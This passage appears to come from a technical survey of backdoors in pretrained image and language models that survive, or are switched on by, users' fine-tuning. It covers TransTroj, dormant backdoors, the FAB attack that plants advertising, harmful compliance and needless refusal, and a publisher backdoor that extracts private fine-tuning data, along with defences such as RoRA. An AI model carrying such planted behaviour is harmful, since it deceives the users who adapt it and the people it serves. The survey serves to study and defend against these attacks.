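| ViT-B/16, TransTroj | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

TransTroj's ASR never fell below 91%, while BadEncoder's stayed under 10% in 13 of the 18 cases. On VGG-11, BadEncoder's ASR was 75% on pets, 59% on Caltech 101 and 34% on Caltech 256, but below 10% on the other three tasks. ASR fell as the training sets grew, from 3,680 images for pets to about 6,900 and 23,800 for the Caltech sets and at least 39,200 for the rest. Since every user made 20 passes, more images also meant more training steps. BadEncoder may therefore survive full fine-tuning quite well when the user has little data. ResNet-18 fits this pattern less well because BadEncoder's ASR there was 1.0% on Caltech 101.

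The near-zero results on ViT-B/16 are harder to interpret because the comparison gives no ASR for BadEncoder before fine-tuning. The attack may never have worked on this encoder.

NeuBA's results aren't directly comparable either. The clean ResNet-18 control for NeuBA classified 60.4% of pets correctly, while the control for the other two attacks got 88.1%, so the models or their training must have differed in some other way. NeuBA also doesn't target a particular class. Jin and colleagues point out that its original success rate on images counts any misclassification, so counting only hits on one target label may understate the harm. Better evidence that fine-tuning weakens NeuBA comes from Caltech 256, where its ASR fell from 97.3% after the second pass to 46.3% after the twelfth. TransTroj's ASR hardly changed during training, and its largest drop was from 99.7% to 98.7% on Caltech 101.

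TransTroj also usually preserved clean accuracy to within a point. The largest drops were on pets, where VGG-11 and ViT-B/16 each lost about 3.5 points.

In the same study, fine-tuning the CLIP encoder gave the user almost no protection against TransTroj. With the encoder frozen, the attack success rate was 100% on CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. After full fine-tuning, it stayed at 100% on CIFAR-100 and fell to 98.9% on Caltech 101 and 99.1% on Caltech 256.

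### How much of this is the trigger alone?

The search for TransTroj's trigger uses only the clean encoder, so the trigger might also work as an adversarial pattern on models fine-tuned from clean weights. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, which changes only the images, reports that its patterns still worked well on STL10 after the user trained both the encoder and the head. It attributes this to a well-trained encoder changing very little during such fine-tuning.

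Wang and colleagues report a test in which the attacker trains the weights in the usual way but uses an ordinary trigger, with "sunflower" as the target class and ResNet-18 as the encoder. They don't report the reverse, how often their trigger works on a clean control.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 68.8% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Wavy stripes | 1.4% | 90.6% | 74.7% |
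| Random noise | 1.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Optimised pattern | 100% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

If the weights are changed but the trigger isn't optimised, the backdoor survives fine-tuning on some tasks but not others. The optimised trigger is clearly necessary for reliable survival, but whether the weight changes are also necessary remains open. The paper's plot of output vectors suggests that they help, since triggered images lie near the target class before the backdoor training and merge with it afterwards. However, the plot doesn't show how a clean model would respond to the trigger after fine-tuning. Without that comparison, the figures near 100% show that the attack works after full fine-tuning, but not how much of that success comes from a surviving backdoor.

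Resetting layers gives some indirect evidence about the weights. Before fine-tuning on pets, the user reset the last few convolutional layers of ResNet-18 to random values. The ASR stayed high until the reset reached the last four layers, when it fell from 99.7% to 32.9% and clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 79.5%. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the last layer or two. But these results are consistent with either a planted backdoor or an adversarial pattern, because resetting four layers also destroys the ordinary features that the trigger imitates.

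### What the attacker still has to know

TransTroj needs no data from the user's task, but the attacker must choose a target class before release, and the user's task must include that class. Wang and colleagues describe this as needing no prior knowledge of the task. A trigger targeting the sunflower class worked on CIFAR-100 and both Caltech datasets because all three include that class. It can't produce that label in a traffic-sign classifier, which has no sunflower class.

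An attacker can plant several triggers in case one doesn't match the user's task. One ResNet-18 had five, for a leopard, a yield sign, a sunflower, a dog and a Samoyed. After separate fine-tuning on five tasks, each trigger produced its class at least 98% of the time. This helps an attacker who can guess what users will want to recognise, such as stop signs. It is less useful against a company's private categories, because the web may have no pictures of them.

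The reference pictures must also look like the user's own examples of the class. In a test with a single reference image, a photograph of a dog, the ASR was only 6.4% because the user's classifier misclassified it. Averaging ten pictures reduces this risk, as it did for BadEncoder's trucks. NeuBA and the text attacks with preset vectors avoid it.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

*GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses a trigger that varies from image to image, unlike BadEncoder's square and TransTroj's pattern. A neural network hides a short message in each picture as an almost invisible watermark, making changes that depend on the picture. The attacker then trains the image encoder with BadEncoder's three losses.

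This mainly affects defences that look for a fixed pattern. One lays other images over the input and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, which tends to happen when a patch determines the label. On traffic signs, this check cut BadEncoder's ASR from 98.6% to 14.5%, but GhostEncoder's only from 65.2% to 65.1%.

The varying trigger is harder to plant. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, GhostEncoder's attack success rate was 96.6% on STL10 but only 24.4% on house numbers, barely above the clean control's 21.0%. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 81.8% to 64.9%, which a user would probably notice. The attack also required adjusting the watermark's strength to the user's type of data. The encoder was frozen in all of these tests, so they don't show whether a backdoor with a varying trigger would survive fine-tuning of the encoder.

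## Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

BadEncoder and TransTroj work as soon as the attacker publishes the model, and the attacker's problem is to keep them working. A dormant backdoor is inactive in the published model and becomes active through the user's own fine-tuning. With θ_P for the published weights, θ_0 for clean ones and FT for the user's fine-tuning, this means

ASR(θ_P) ≈ ASR(θ_0) and ASR(FT(θ_P)) > ASR(FT(θ_0))

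A latent backdoor is also inactive at release, but only because the published model lacks the target class. A dormant backdoor can target a class the model already has, because fine-tuning activates it by changing the weights.

The persistence ratio is not useful for backdoors that fine-tuning switches on. When the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 0.28% to 99.52%, the ratio is about 355, mostly because the first number is so small.

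### Hiding a finished backdoor

An attacker can make a dormant backdoor by planting an ordinary one and then hiding it. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) did this in image classifiers by altering the last layers to cancel what the earlier ones had learned. Suppose the earlier layers still add 3 to the target's score whenever the trigger appears, and the altered layers subtract 3. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them does nothing to preserve this balance. If fine-tuning shrinks the subtraction to 1, the trigger adds 2 again. The attack also exploits batch normalisation, in which layers rescale their signals using averages from the data. The attacker freezes those averages while hiding the backdoor, and the user's training updates them, which amplifies the suppressed signals.

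Jin and colleagues also plant first and hide afterwards. Their hiding step adds the penalty

max(0, m + z_target − z_other)

where z_target is the target label's score on a triggered image, z_other is the highest score of any other label, and m is a safety margin. The penalty disappears once some other label wins by at least m. This only hides the backdoor. To make it return, the attacker chooses the trigger beforehand by testing it on several copies of the model that the attacker has fine-tuned.

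### Simulating the user's training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, make that kind of simulation part of the training itself. At each stage the attacker takes the current weights θ_p, fine-tunes them for a few steps on proxy data, and calls the result θ′_p. The attacker then adjusts θ_p and the trigger δ together to minimise

L(M(x + δ; θ′_p), y_t) + λ_u L(M(x; θ′_p), y) + λ_s KL(P(x; θ_c) ‖ P(x; θ_p))

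M is the model, x a clean image with label y, y_t the target label and θ_c the original clean weights. The first two terms require the simulated user's model to output y_t when the trigger is present and to classify clean images correctly. The third uses the weights the attacker will publish. KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities (P) are, so this term keeps the published model's predictions close to the clean model's.

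As printed, the third term compares the two models on clean images only, so nothing in the objective directly penalises the published model for responding to the trigger. Yet in the paper's ablation, the ASR before fine-tuning was 0.3% with both the simulation and the imitation term, compared with 85.0% without the simulation and 99.2% with the simulation but without the imitation term. The paper doesn't explain why the combination suppresses the response to the trigger when neither part does so alone.

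### Results on five image collections

The experiments used CLIP's image encoder. The proxy data was ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The simulated user adapted the model with LoRA on 16 images per class. The table gives the ASR before and after this training. BadCLIP is an earlier backdoor designed for CLIP.

| User's data | BadNets-style | BadCLIP | Dormant Backdoor | Clean accuracy, Dormant Backdoor | Clean accuracy, clean control |
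|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 91.2% → 4.5% | 98.5% → 98.1% | 0.1% → 99.2% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Flowers | 99.5% → 20.6% | 100% → 85.3% | 0.1% → 99.2% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| Food | 99.8% → 40.2% | 99.2% → 89.6% | 0.6% → 99.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Pets | 99.4% → 57.0% | 98.8% → 91.2% | 0.1% → 99.6% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| Scenes | 97.9% → 63.6% | 99.9% → 74.2% | 0.2% → 99.7% | 76.7% | 75.6% |

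These are the most striking activation rates in the literature on dormant backdoors, but the set-up leaves some doubt about them. The attacker optimises the trigger, so it might fool some clean models too, and the paper reports no ASR for a clean control. A trigger that also fools clean models is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the rates were near zero when the model was released.

The claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's task is harder to accept. Li and colleagues argue that a concept such as "dog" looks much the same to a pretrained model in any dataset, which would help the attacker if the user's labels include dogs. But they used the first class of each dataset as the target, and they don't explain how an attacker who has only ImageNet would tie the trigger to the first class in a dataset of flower images.

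They also varied the fine-tuning method on the everyday objects. The ASR was 96.5% with full fine-tuning, 99.5% with LoRA, 95.9% when the user trained only the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds), and 94.1% with prompt tuning. The default result in this test matches the result of an easier experiment, in which the attacker had half of the collection's classes and the user had the other half. The proxy data was therefore probably closer to the user's data than ImageNet is.

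Li and colleagues attribute this robustness to regularities shared by all gradient-based training. Yet prompt tuning does not change the published weights, and bias tuning changes very few of them, so neither follows the path that the attacker simulated. Perhaps the backdoor is only barely off in the published model, so many different changes can turn it on.

### Language models that change after fine-tuning

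Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built language models that behave normally until somebody fine-tunes them. Their attack, FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors), mostly plants behaviour that needs no trigger in the input, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. After fine-tuning, every user of the model is exposed to it. The attacker minimises

λ₁ KL(θ, θ_r) + λ₂ L_adv(ft(θ)) + λ₃ L_adv(θ + ε)

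where θ_r is a well-behaved reference model, ft is a short simulated fine-tuning run, L_adv is low when the model shows the planted behaviour, and ε is random noise. Computing the exact gradient of the middle term would mean differentiating through every simulated step. FAB instead takes the gradient at the end of the simulated run and applies it to the starting weights. The noise term stands in for all the kinds of fine-tuning that the attacker didn't simulate.

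The team tested three behaviours: naming a fast-food chain in answers to unrelated questions, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. Each cell gives the rate of the behaviour, with the clean control's rate in brackets.

| Behaviour and model | At release | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 3.2-1B | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 11.3% (0.0%) | 27.5% (0.0%) | 48.3% (0.0%) |
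| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.6% (0.0%) | 47.2% (0.0%) | 65.3% (0.0%) | 43.8% (0.0%) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 3.2-1B | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 3.2-3B | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
| Refusal, Llama 3.2-1B | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | not tested |
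| Refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | not tested |

The controls matter most for harmful compliance, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens a model's safeguards. The attack still raised harmful compliance by 41 to 73 points over the controls. The advertising and refusal attacks failed when the user trained on general instructions, probably because that data consists of plain, helpful answers to questions like those in the test.

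The stress test by Gloaguen and colleagues suggests that the attack is less robust to the user's choices than they claim. For advertising on the smaller Llama model, they changed one setting at a time and averaged five runs. The rate after medical questions fell from 43.6% to 8.8% with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 0.6% with double the learning rate, 4.8% with a fifth of the learning rate, and 0.4% with plain gradient descent. Only three of the nine alternative settings kept the rate above 10% on any of the three datasets. One of them, five times as much training, left it at 31.1% after medical questions.

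A rate of 4% is still clear evidence of the planted behaviour, since clean models practically never name the restaurant. It would also be enough for an advertiser whose model answers thousands of questions a day, but not for an attacker who needs reliable control.

The original experiments stopped at 3 billion parameters because the simulation takes a lot of computation. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) extended FAB to agents that call software tools or operate a screen, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. After harmless fine-tuning, the agents took harmful actions up to 93.9% of the time, including kinds of action that the attacker hadn't trained them to take. One agent could also carry several planted behaviours, which the same fine-tuning activated together.

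To avoid detection, the attacker has to make the published model look safe, so their defence has the user record the model's answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning. At each step of fine-tuning, the method previews the next update and penalises it if it would make the recorded answers less likely. It also penalises updates that would make the model give those answers to harmless versions of the requests, so that the model doesn't start refusing everything. This cut harmful actions to at most 14.2%. But the user must already have examples of the harm, and a set of harmful requests wouldn't reveal covert advertising or a backdoor with a secret trigger.

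### BadBone

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) targets users who never change the published weights. In visual prompt learning, the user trains a border of pixels placed around every image and reads the frozen model's existing outputs as new labels. Output 1 of an ImageNet classifier, for instance, might stand for "automobile". The backdoor activates only when an image has both the learned border and the trigger, here a small white square.

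The attacker alternates between learning a border as the user would, with the weights fixed, and training the weights with the border fixed. The second step uses triggered images, clean images from the user's kind of task, and ImageNet pictures to preserve the model's original abilities. On a ResNet-50, the attack success rate was 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.2% on house numbers and 96.9% on satellite images, compared with 12.4%, 23.0% and 10.7% for clean controls.

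The user would be pleased with the model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 91.0%, compared with 51.6% for a clean control. It was higher because the attacker had already trained the model on similar pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 72.0%.

The evidence that the backdoor is inactive without the border has a flaw. Yang and colleagues put the trigger on ImageNet pictures and report that the clean and backdoored ResNet-50 each misclassified 24.16% of them. But the backdoored model misclassifies 28.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the trigger would have had to lower its error rate to exactly the clean model's. They may have tested the clean model twice by mistake.

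### How much the attacker has to guess

Activation in all these attacks may depend on how well the attacker guessed the user's training, and for image models the evidence mostly supports this. Jin and colleagues compared several attacks when the attacker had one collection of satellite pictures and the user fine-tuned every weight of a ResNet-50 on another. Both collections included the target class, "parking lot". Their own backdoor flipped 87.5% of eligible images, while a version of FAB flipped 17.9% and Hibernated Backdoor, which aligns the gradients of clean and triggered images, flipped 12.3%. In a CLIP model, FAB's backdoor was visible at release and fine-tuning then erased it, the reverse of what a dormant backdoor should do.

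Even the successful attack needs pictures from the user's type of task and a target class that means the same thing in both datasets, and Jin and colleagues don't claim that it carries over to unrelated tasks. They didn't test the attack by Li and colleagues, who make the broader claim. BadBone has similar limits. When its attacker prepared the model with photographs of faces and the user wanted to classify CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 79.3%, but clean accuracy was 11.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. BadBone's attacker must also know how the model's outputs will be matched to the user's labels, although a publisher can recommend a mapping.

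In FAB's experiments on language models, by contrast, knowing the user's dataset made the attack less effective. When the attacker simulated fine-tuning on general instructions, the advertising rate was 40.1% after the user trained on medical questions. When the attacker simulated it on the medical questions themselves, the rate was 2.1%. Code and mathematics showed the same pattern. The two cases may differ because an image backdoor has to produce a particular label that the user's data defines, whereas advertising can appear in almost any answer. FAB's attacker instead depends on the user choosing a suitable learning rate and training method. But many users keep the default settings of popular software, and an attacker who publishes one model to thousands of people doesn't need the backdoor to activate for all of them.

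### Testing the adapted model

A clean test result on the published model is therefore weak evidence that a model fine-tuned from it is also clean. Li and colleagues' checkpoint passed all seven defences they tried, and FAB's models looked normal in safety tests before fine-tuning. The user needs to test the model again after adapting it and after each later round of training.

The second test should cover more than the user's own task. Someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics and then tests only its mathematics won't notice if the model has started advertising restaurants or helping with harmful requests. Gloaguen and colleagues found that their planted behaviours appeared within a few hundred steps, so a user can look for them early in training. They also suggest adding noise to the weights, or storing them at lower precision, which takes little compute and may bring out the behaviour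 before fine-tuning.

A backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to find, because ordinary tests of the adapted model won't contain the trigger either. After adaptation, scanning methods at least have an active backdoor to find, but they may still miss it. Two scanners flagged none of the six BadBone models they were run on with the border in place.

### Recovering the user's training data

A publisher can also plant a behaviour that lets it steal the data used to fine-tune its model. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* describes an attack in which the publisher trains a language model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating verbatim a question from its training data that begins with a given word. A company then fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers and offers it to the public. The publisher can only send messages to the model and read the replies, but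 it can still obtain the company's questions by giving the secret instruction.

This works because common fine-tuning software computes the loss on the questions as well as the answers, so the model memorises both. The planted instruction gives the publisher a way to get the memorised questions out. One version of the attack uses reinforcement learning with the reward

2|p| / (|x| + |r|)

where x is the closest real question, r is the model's reply, p is the opening stretch that they share, and the bars denote length. If both have 20 tokens and the first 15 match, the reward is 2 × 15 / 40 = 0.75.

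The experiments used four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and two private datasets of 5,000 examples each. Over 99% of the private questions did not appear in the publisher's own data. The publisher recovered up to 76.3% of the private questions exactly without knowing how they began, and up to 94.9% with a full list of their opening words. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack recovered 39.6% of the questions, compared with 9.1% from a clean control given the same instruction, so the backdoor accounts for most of the leak.

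The publisher needs many replies, which might attract attention. The main tests used 2,000 replies for each opening word, or 100,000 for the 50 most common words. Those 50 words began 88.5% of the questions in one dataset and 96.4% in the other. The replies include invented questions, so the publisher has to guess which are real.

The fine-tuned model inherits the published model's ability to reproduce training data on instruction, and the user's training gives it new data to reproduce. The attack therefore counts as inheritance even though it causes no misclassification. The reply is harmful because it accurately copies private data. The publisher couldn't have specified that reply at release, so an ASR for one fixed target doesn't apply. The published model already responds to the instruction with questions from the publisher's data, so the behaviour isn't dormant before fine-tuning.

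A company could try asking the model, in the company's own words, for its training questions. This exposed a backdoor planted with a plainly worded instruction, as the model revealed 26.7% of the questions, compared with 4.6% for a clean control. The same probe recovered only 6.2% when the publisher had used a nonsense phrase instead. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single example, reduced the leak but made the model considerably worse. Since the attack depends on the model memorising the questions, computing the loss only on the answers should remove much of what the publisher can steal.

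## How the choice of fine-tuning method affects survival

One user's fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in the published weights intact while another's removes most of it, because they use different methods. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, adapted poisoned language models using full fine-tuning, LoRA and methods that train only a few added vectors. Every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% at release.

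The attacker poisoned 800 to 1,500 examples and kept the labels correct by adding the trigger only to texts that already belonged to the target class. The attacker also used proxy data: IMDb for the SST-2 film reviews, other film reviews for product reviews, and SST-2 for CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed everyday sentence or a particular sentence structure.

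### Full fine-tuning and LoRA from the same weights

The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Task and trigger | BERT, full | BERT, LoRA | RoBERTa, full | RoBERTa, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 13.8% | 99.7% | 33.7% | 100% |
| Film reviews, fixed sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 9.4% | 87.1% | 14.2% | 100% |
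| Film reviews, structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 58.5% | 71.1% | 47.2% | 70.9% |
| Product reviews, rare word | 43.2% | 92.6% | 46.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| CoLA, rare word | 99.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CoLA, structure | 24.0% | 16.5% | 30.2% | 35.4% | 60.9% | 74.8% |

On film reviews with a rare-word trigger, LoRA left the backdoor practically intact in all three models, while full fine-tuning removed between a fifth and most of it. The backdoor may be almost gone from the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.8%, since clean BERT classifiers in other studies misclassified 4% to 9% of triggered film reviews. Zhao and colleagues report no ASR for a clean control, so exactly how much of the backdoor remained is unknown.

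The gap is smaller when the trigger is a sentence structure, and on CoLA with BERT it reverses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such structures also occur in the user's clean data, which would give any training method a chance to weaken the backdoor.

The rare-word results on CoLA, near 100% under both methods, are the hardest to interpret. The target label means "ungrammatical" in the dataset's usual coding, and inserting a nonsense word arguably makes a sentence ungrammatical. A clean model might therefore give the attacker's label quite often. But a later defence reduced the same measure to about 5% on BERT while keeping accuracy normal, so a good classifier doesn't have to label these sentences ungrammatical. Testing a clean model on the same sentences would have shown how much of the result was due to the backdoor.

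Backdoor survival depends on the model as much as on the task. After full fine-tuning on film reviews, the rare-word backdoor still had an ASR of 98.6% in Vicuna-7B, a chatbot derived from LLaMA, but 32.8% in MPT-7B, which is the same size. With LoRA, the ASR was 100% in both. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues also found that attack results depended heavily on the model and didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

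Backdoors generally survive full fine-tuning better when the attacker has the user's own data instead of proxy data. On film reviews, having the user's data raised the ASR in eight of nine combinations of model and trigger, and the average rose from 43% to 66%. The exception was the rare-word trigger in BERT, where the ASR fell from 77.6% to 45.8%. Backdoors also survived LoRA better than full fine-tuning on news stories with four possible topics, where 99.5% of rare-word attacks still worked on BERT after LoRA, compared with 45.7% after full fine-tuning.

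### Training a few added vectors

On film reviews with the rare-word trigger, the ASR stayed at 98.8% or higher in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, both with prompt tuning and with a variant called P-tuning v1. With P-tuning v2, which has more trainable parameters, the ASR was 98.3% in BERT but only 43.8% in RoBERTa. Averaged over the three triggers, RoBERTa's ASR was 90.4% with v1 and 58.8% with v2. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parameters, but the two methods also differ in design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of parameter count.

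Like LoRA, these methods leave the published weights alone, and clean training rewards the additions only for improving the user's task.

Zhao and colleagues used this persistence to detect triggered inputs. The user takes a second copy of the suspect model and trains added vectors on clean texts with random labels. The copy's confidence falls on ordinary texts, because random labels have no pattern to learn, but stays high on triggered ones. The user then rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. For LLaMA with LoRA, the detector cut the success rate of rare-word attacks on film reviews from 100% to zero and lowered accuracy by about one point. When the trigger was a sentence structure, 29% of attacks still succeeded. The model keeps its backdoor, so the detector has to run for as long as the model is in use.

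### Singular values and the strength of an update

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen argue that LoRA's poor record of removing backdoors has less to do with the low rank of its weight update than with the update's strength and direction. Low rank is the more obvious explanation, because an update built from two thin matrices can't make every change that a full matrix can.

They measure strength by singular values. A weight matrix turns one vector into another and stretches some directions more than others. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) triples the length of a vector along the first axis and halves the length of one along the second, so its singular values are 3 and 0.5. Every matrix has singular values, though the directions it stretches need not lie along the axes and it may also rotate them. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which the matrix can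 scale a vector's length, and the rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. A rank-8 correction has at most eight nonzero singular values, but they can be arbitrarily large.

With LoRA, the weights after fine-tuning are

W′ = W_pre + s ΔW

where W_pre is the published matrix, ΔW is the product of the two thin matrices and s is a scaling factor that the user sets. Luong and Chen ask how large s must be before the clean task wins on a triggered input. They study a linear classifier, a single matrix that turns an input vector of length 1 into one score per label. The attacker's label beats the correct one as long as the margin, the correct label's score minus the attacker's, is negative. Their answer is the threshold

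s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W_pre and ΔW. The value ρ_bd measures how strongly the published matrix favours the attacker's label on the triggered input, as a share of the maximum possible for a matrix of its strength. The update pushes clean inputs towards the correct label with at least a share ρ_cl of its possible strength, and adding the trigger changes that push by at most a share ρ_tr of the same possible strength. The result requires the difference ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr to be positive.

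The formula comes from adding the two effects. On a triggered input the margin is at least

√2 × (s ρ_eff σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_pre)

which is positive once s exceeds s*. Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25, σ_pre is 20 and σ_Δ is 1. Then s* = (0.5 / 0.25) × (20 / 1) = 40. The experiments on BERT set s to 2 during training, which puts the expression in brackets at 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, far on the attacker's side. A better-aligned update with ρ_eff = 0.5 would halve the threshold to 20, and making that update ten times stronger would reduce it to 2.

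The proof needs a small correction because it assumes that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd but uses the opposite bound, so ρ_bd has to be the exact value. With that change, any s above s* guarantees that the correct label scores higher than the attacker's. A smaller s may also be enough, because the calculation assumes the least helpful update that the ρ values allow.

A real language model also has dozens of matrices, with nonlinear steps between them that rescale the signals. Doubling one correction doesn't necessarily double its effect on the answer, so the threshold can't be calculated for BERT or LLaMA, but it is a guide to what might matter in them.

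### Is low rank the problem?

Luong and Chen's best evidence comes from a test on LLaMA. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on film reviews, then multiplied the learned weight update by increasingly large factors. The attack success rate (ASR) for rare-word triggers stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its rank, so low rank alone didn't prevent the update from overriding the backdoor. At a factor of 128, the classifier also lost accuracy on clean inputs.

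Other low-rank methods also left a lower ASR than full fine-tuning when the trigger was a rare word. PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA are versions of LoRA that start from different matrices or split up the correction differently. For BERT on film reviews, the ASR was 42.6% with PiSSA, 56.1% with DoRA and 35.1% with OLoRA, compared with 77.6% with full fine-tuning. With the fixed-sentence trigger, however, the ASR was almost 100% for all three.

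The paper's measurements of real updates are less conclusive. LoRA's largest singular values were far below those of the published weights in every layer plotted, but the paper doesn't give the same measurement for full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning's updates are just as weak, strength can't explain why it forgets more. As evidence on direction, the paper reports a low but nonzero similarity between LoRA's main direction and the published matrix's main directions. Random directions would also show some similarity, and nobody established that those published directions carry the trigger.

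They also suggest that LoRA has little to learn because the attacker has already trained the model on a similar task. The poisoned BERT classified 75.8% of SST-2 reviews correctly before any fine-tuning. But LLaMA scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing, so it had nearly everything to learn. Its backdoor still worked 100% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning.

The claim that low rank isn't decisive looks sound. Weakness and poor alignment are plausibly the main causes, but this is unproven. A direct test would vary the rank at a fixed update strength and compare the results with full fine-tuning.

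### RoRA

Luong and Chen's proposed remedy, regularised low-rank adaptation (RoRA), has three parts, each meant to lower the threshold or help the update reach it.

During fine-tuning, RoRA randomly switches off a tenth of the published weights' contribution. Performance on the clean task then depends more on the correction, which should raise ρ_cl.

A penalty discourages the correction from using the published matrix's own directions, in the hope of lowering ρ_tr:

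λ (‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

B and A are the thin matrices, U and V hold the published matrix's singular directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes sense only if U and V hold just the leading directions, because a full set for a square matrix covers the whole space, and the penalty would then only shrink the correction.

After training, RoRA multiplies the correction in each of the top three layers by σ_pre / σ_Δ, so that its largest singular value matches that of the published weights. In the worked example, s is then 20, which is still below the threshold of 40 unless RoRA's other two parts have improved the alignment.

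| Trigger and task | BERT, LoRA → RoRA | RoBERTa, LoRA → RoRA | LLaMA, LoRA → RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, film reviews | 99.7% → 7.5% | 99.7% → 6.5% | 100% → 2.3% |
| Rare word, product reviews | 92.6% → 2.7% | 99.9% → 7.3% | 100% → 4.4% |
| Rare word, CoLA | 100% → 4.9% | 100% → 5.7% | 100% → 30.2% |
| Fixed sentence, film reviews | 100% → 10.5% | 87.1% → 17.1% | 100% → 11.9% |
| Fixed sentence, product reviews | 84.2% → 1.5% | 98.8% → 4.8% | 100% → 10.2% |

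RoRA did much better than full fine-tuning in most of these cases, and its accuracy was usually within a couple of points of full fine-tuning's. It failed on CoLA with the fixed sentence, where the ASR was still 60.1% for BERT and 74.9% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's accuracy there was also lower, at 79.4% compared with 85.7% after full fine-tuning.

The comparison is biased towards RoRA because Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for RoRA but copied the figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning from Zhao and colleagues. A user has no trigger to test with, so they couldn't tell which run had weakened the backdoor most.

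Most of RoRA's benefit seems to come from the random switching-off. Alone, it cut LLaMA's ASR on film reviews to 23.0% for the rare word and 12.8% for the sentence, while the penalty alone left ASRs of 77.5% and 98.4%. But the switching-off is sensitive to its rate. At half the recommended rate, LLaMA's rare-word ASR was 54.1%. At three times the recommended rate, the ASR rose sharply and accuracy fell to 88.6%. The drop in accuracy would warn users that the rate is too high, but they would see no sign that it is too low. RoRA also worked unevenly with other versions of LoRA. When added to PiSSA on LLaMA, it left the fixed-sentence backdoor's ASR at 94.4% on product reviews.

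### Learning rate, passes and data

A backdoor's survival also depends on training settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, and the learning rate seems to matter most. Zhao and colleagues found that it was the only setting that markedly affected the attack success rate (ASR) under the lighter methods. Kurita and colleagues had earlier found the same for full fine-tuning of BERT.

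In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha and colleagues studied how the learning rate affects whether backdoors in image classifiers survive fine-tuning. With a learning rate as low as the one used in the original training, the attack success rate remained high after 100 passes over the data. At a learning rate of 0.001, the backdoors faded gradually over 100 passes. At 0.1, they disappeared within one pass, but accuracy fell somewhat.

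Super-fine-tuning repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again. The high rates are meant to disrupt the backdoor, and the low rates to restore the ordinary task. After about ten passes, the peaks drop to 0.001. The tests used models whose users kept the original task, the case where ordinary fine-tuning has the least to correct. One backdoor, triggered by a faint pattern blended into the whole image, still had an attack success rate of 97.8% after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to about 8%, with 93.7% accuracy.

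At an ordinary learning rate, the first pass over the fine-tuning data weakens a backdoor much more than later passes do. When a user fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 model on CIFAR-10, a BadNets backdoor's ASR fell from 94.5% to 37.8% in the first pass and was still 22.1% after the hundredth. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in BERT, where new reviews weakened the triggers far more than repeated ones. But in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, further passes helped the attacker extract private data through the backdoor, though the gains slowed after seven or eight.

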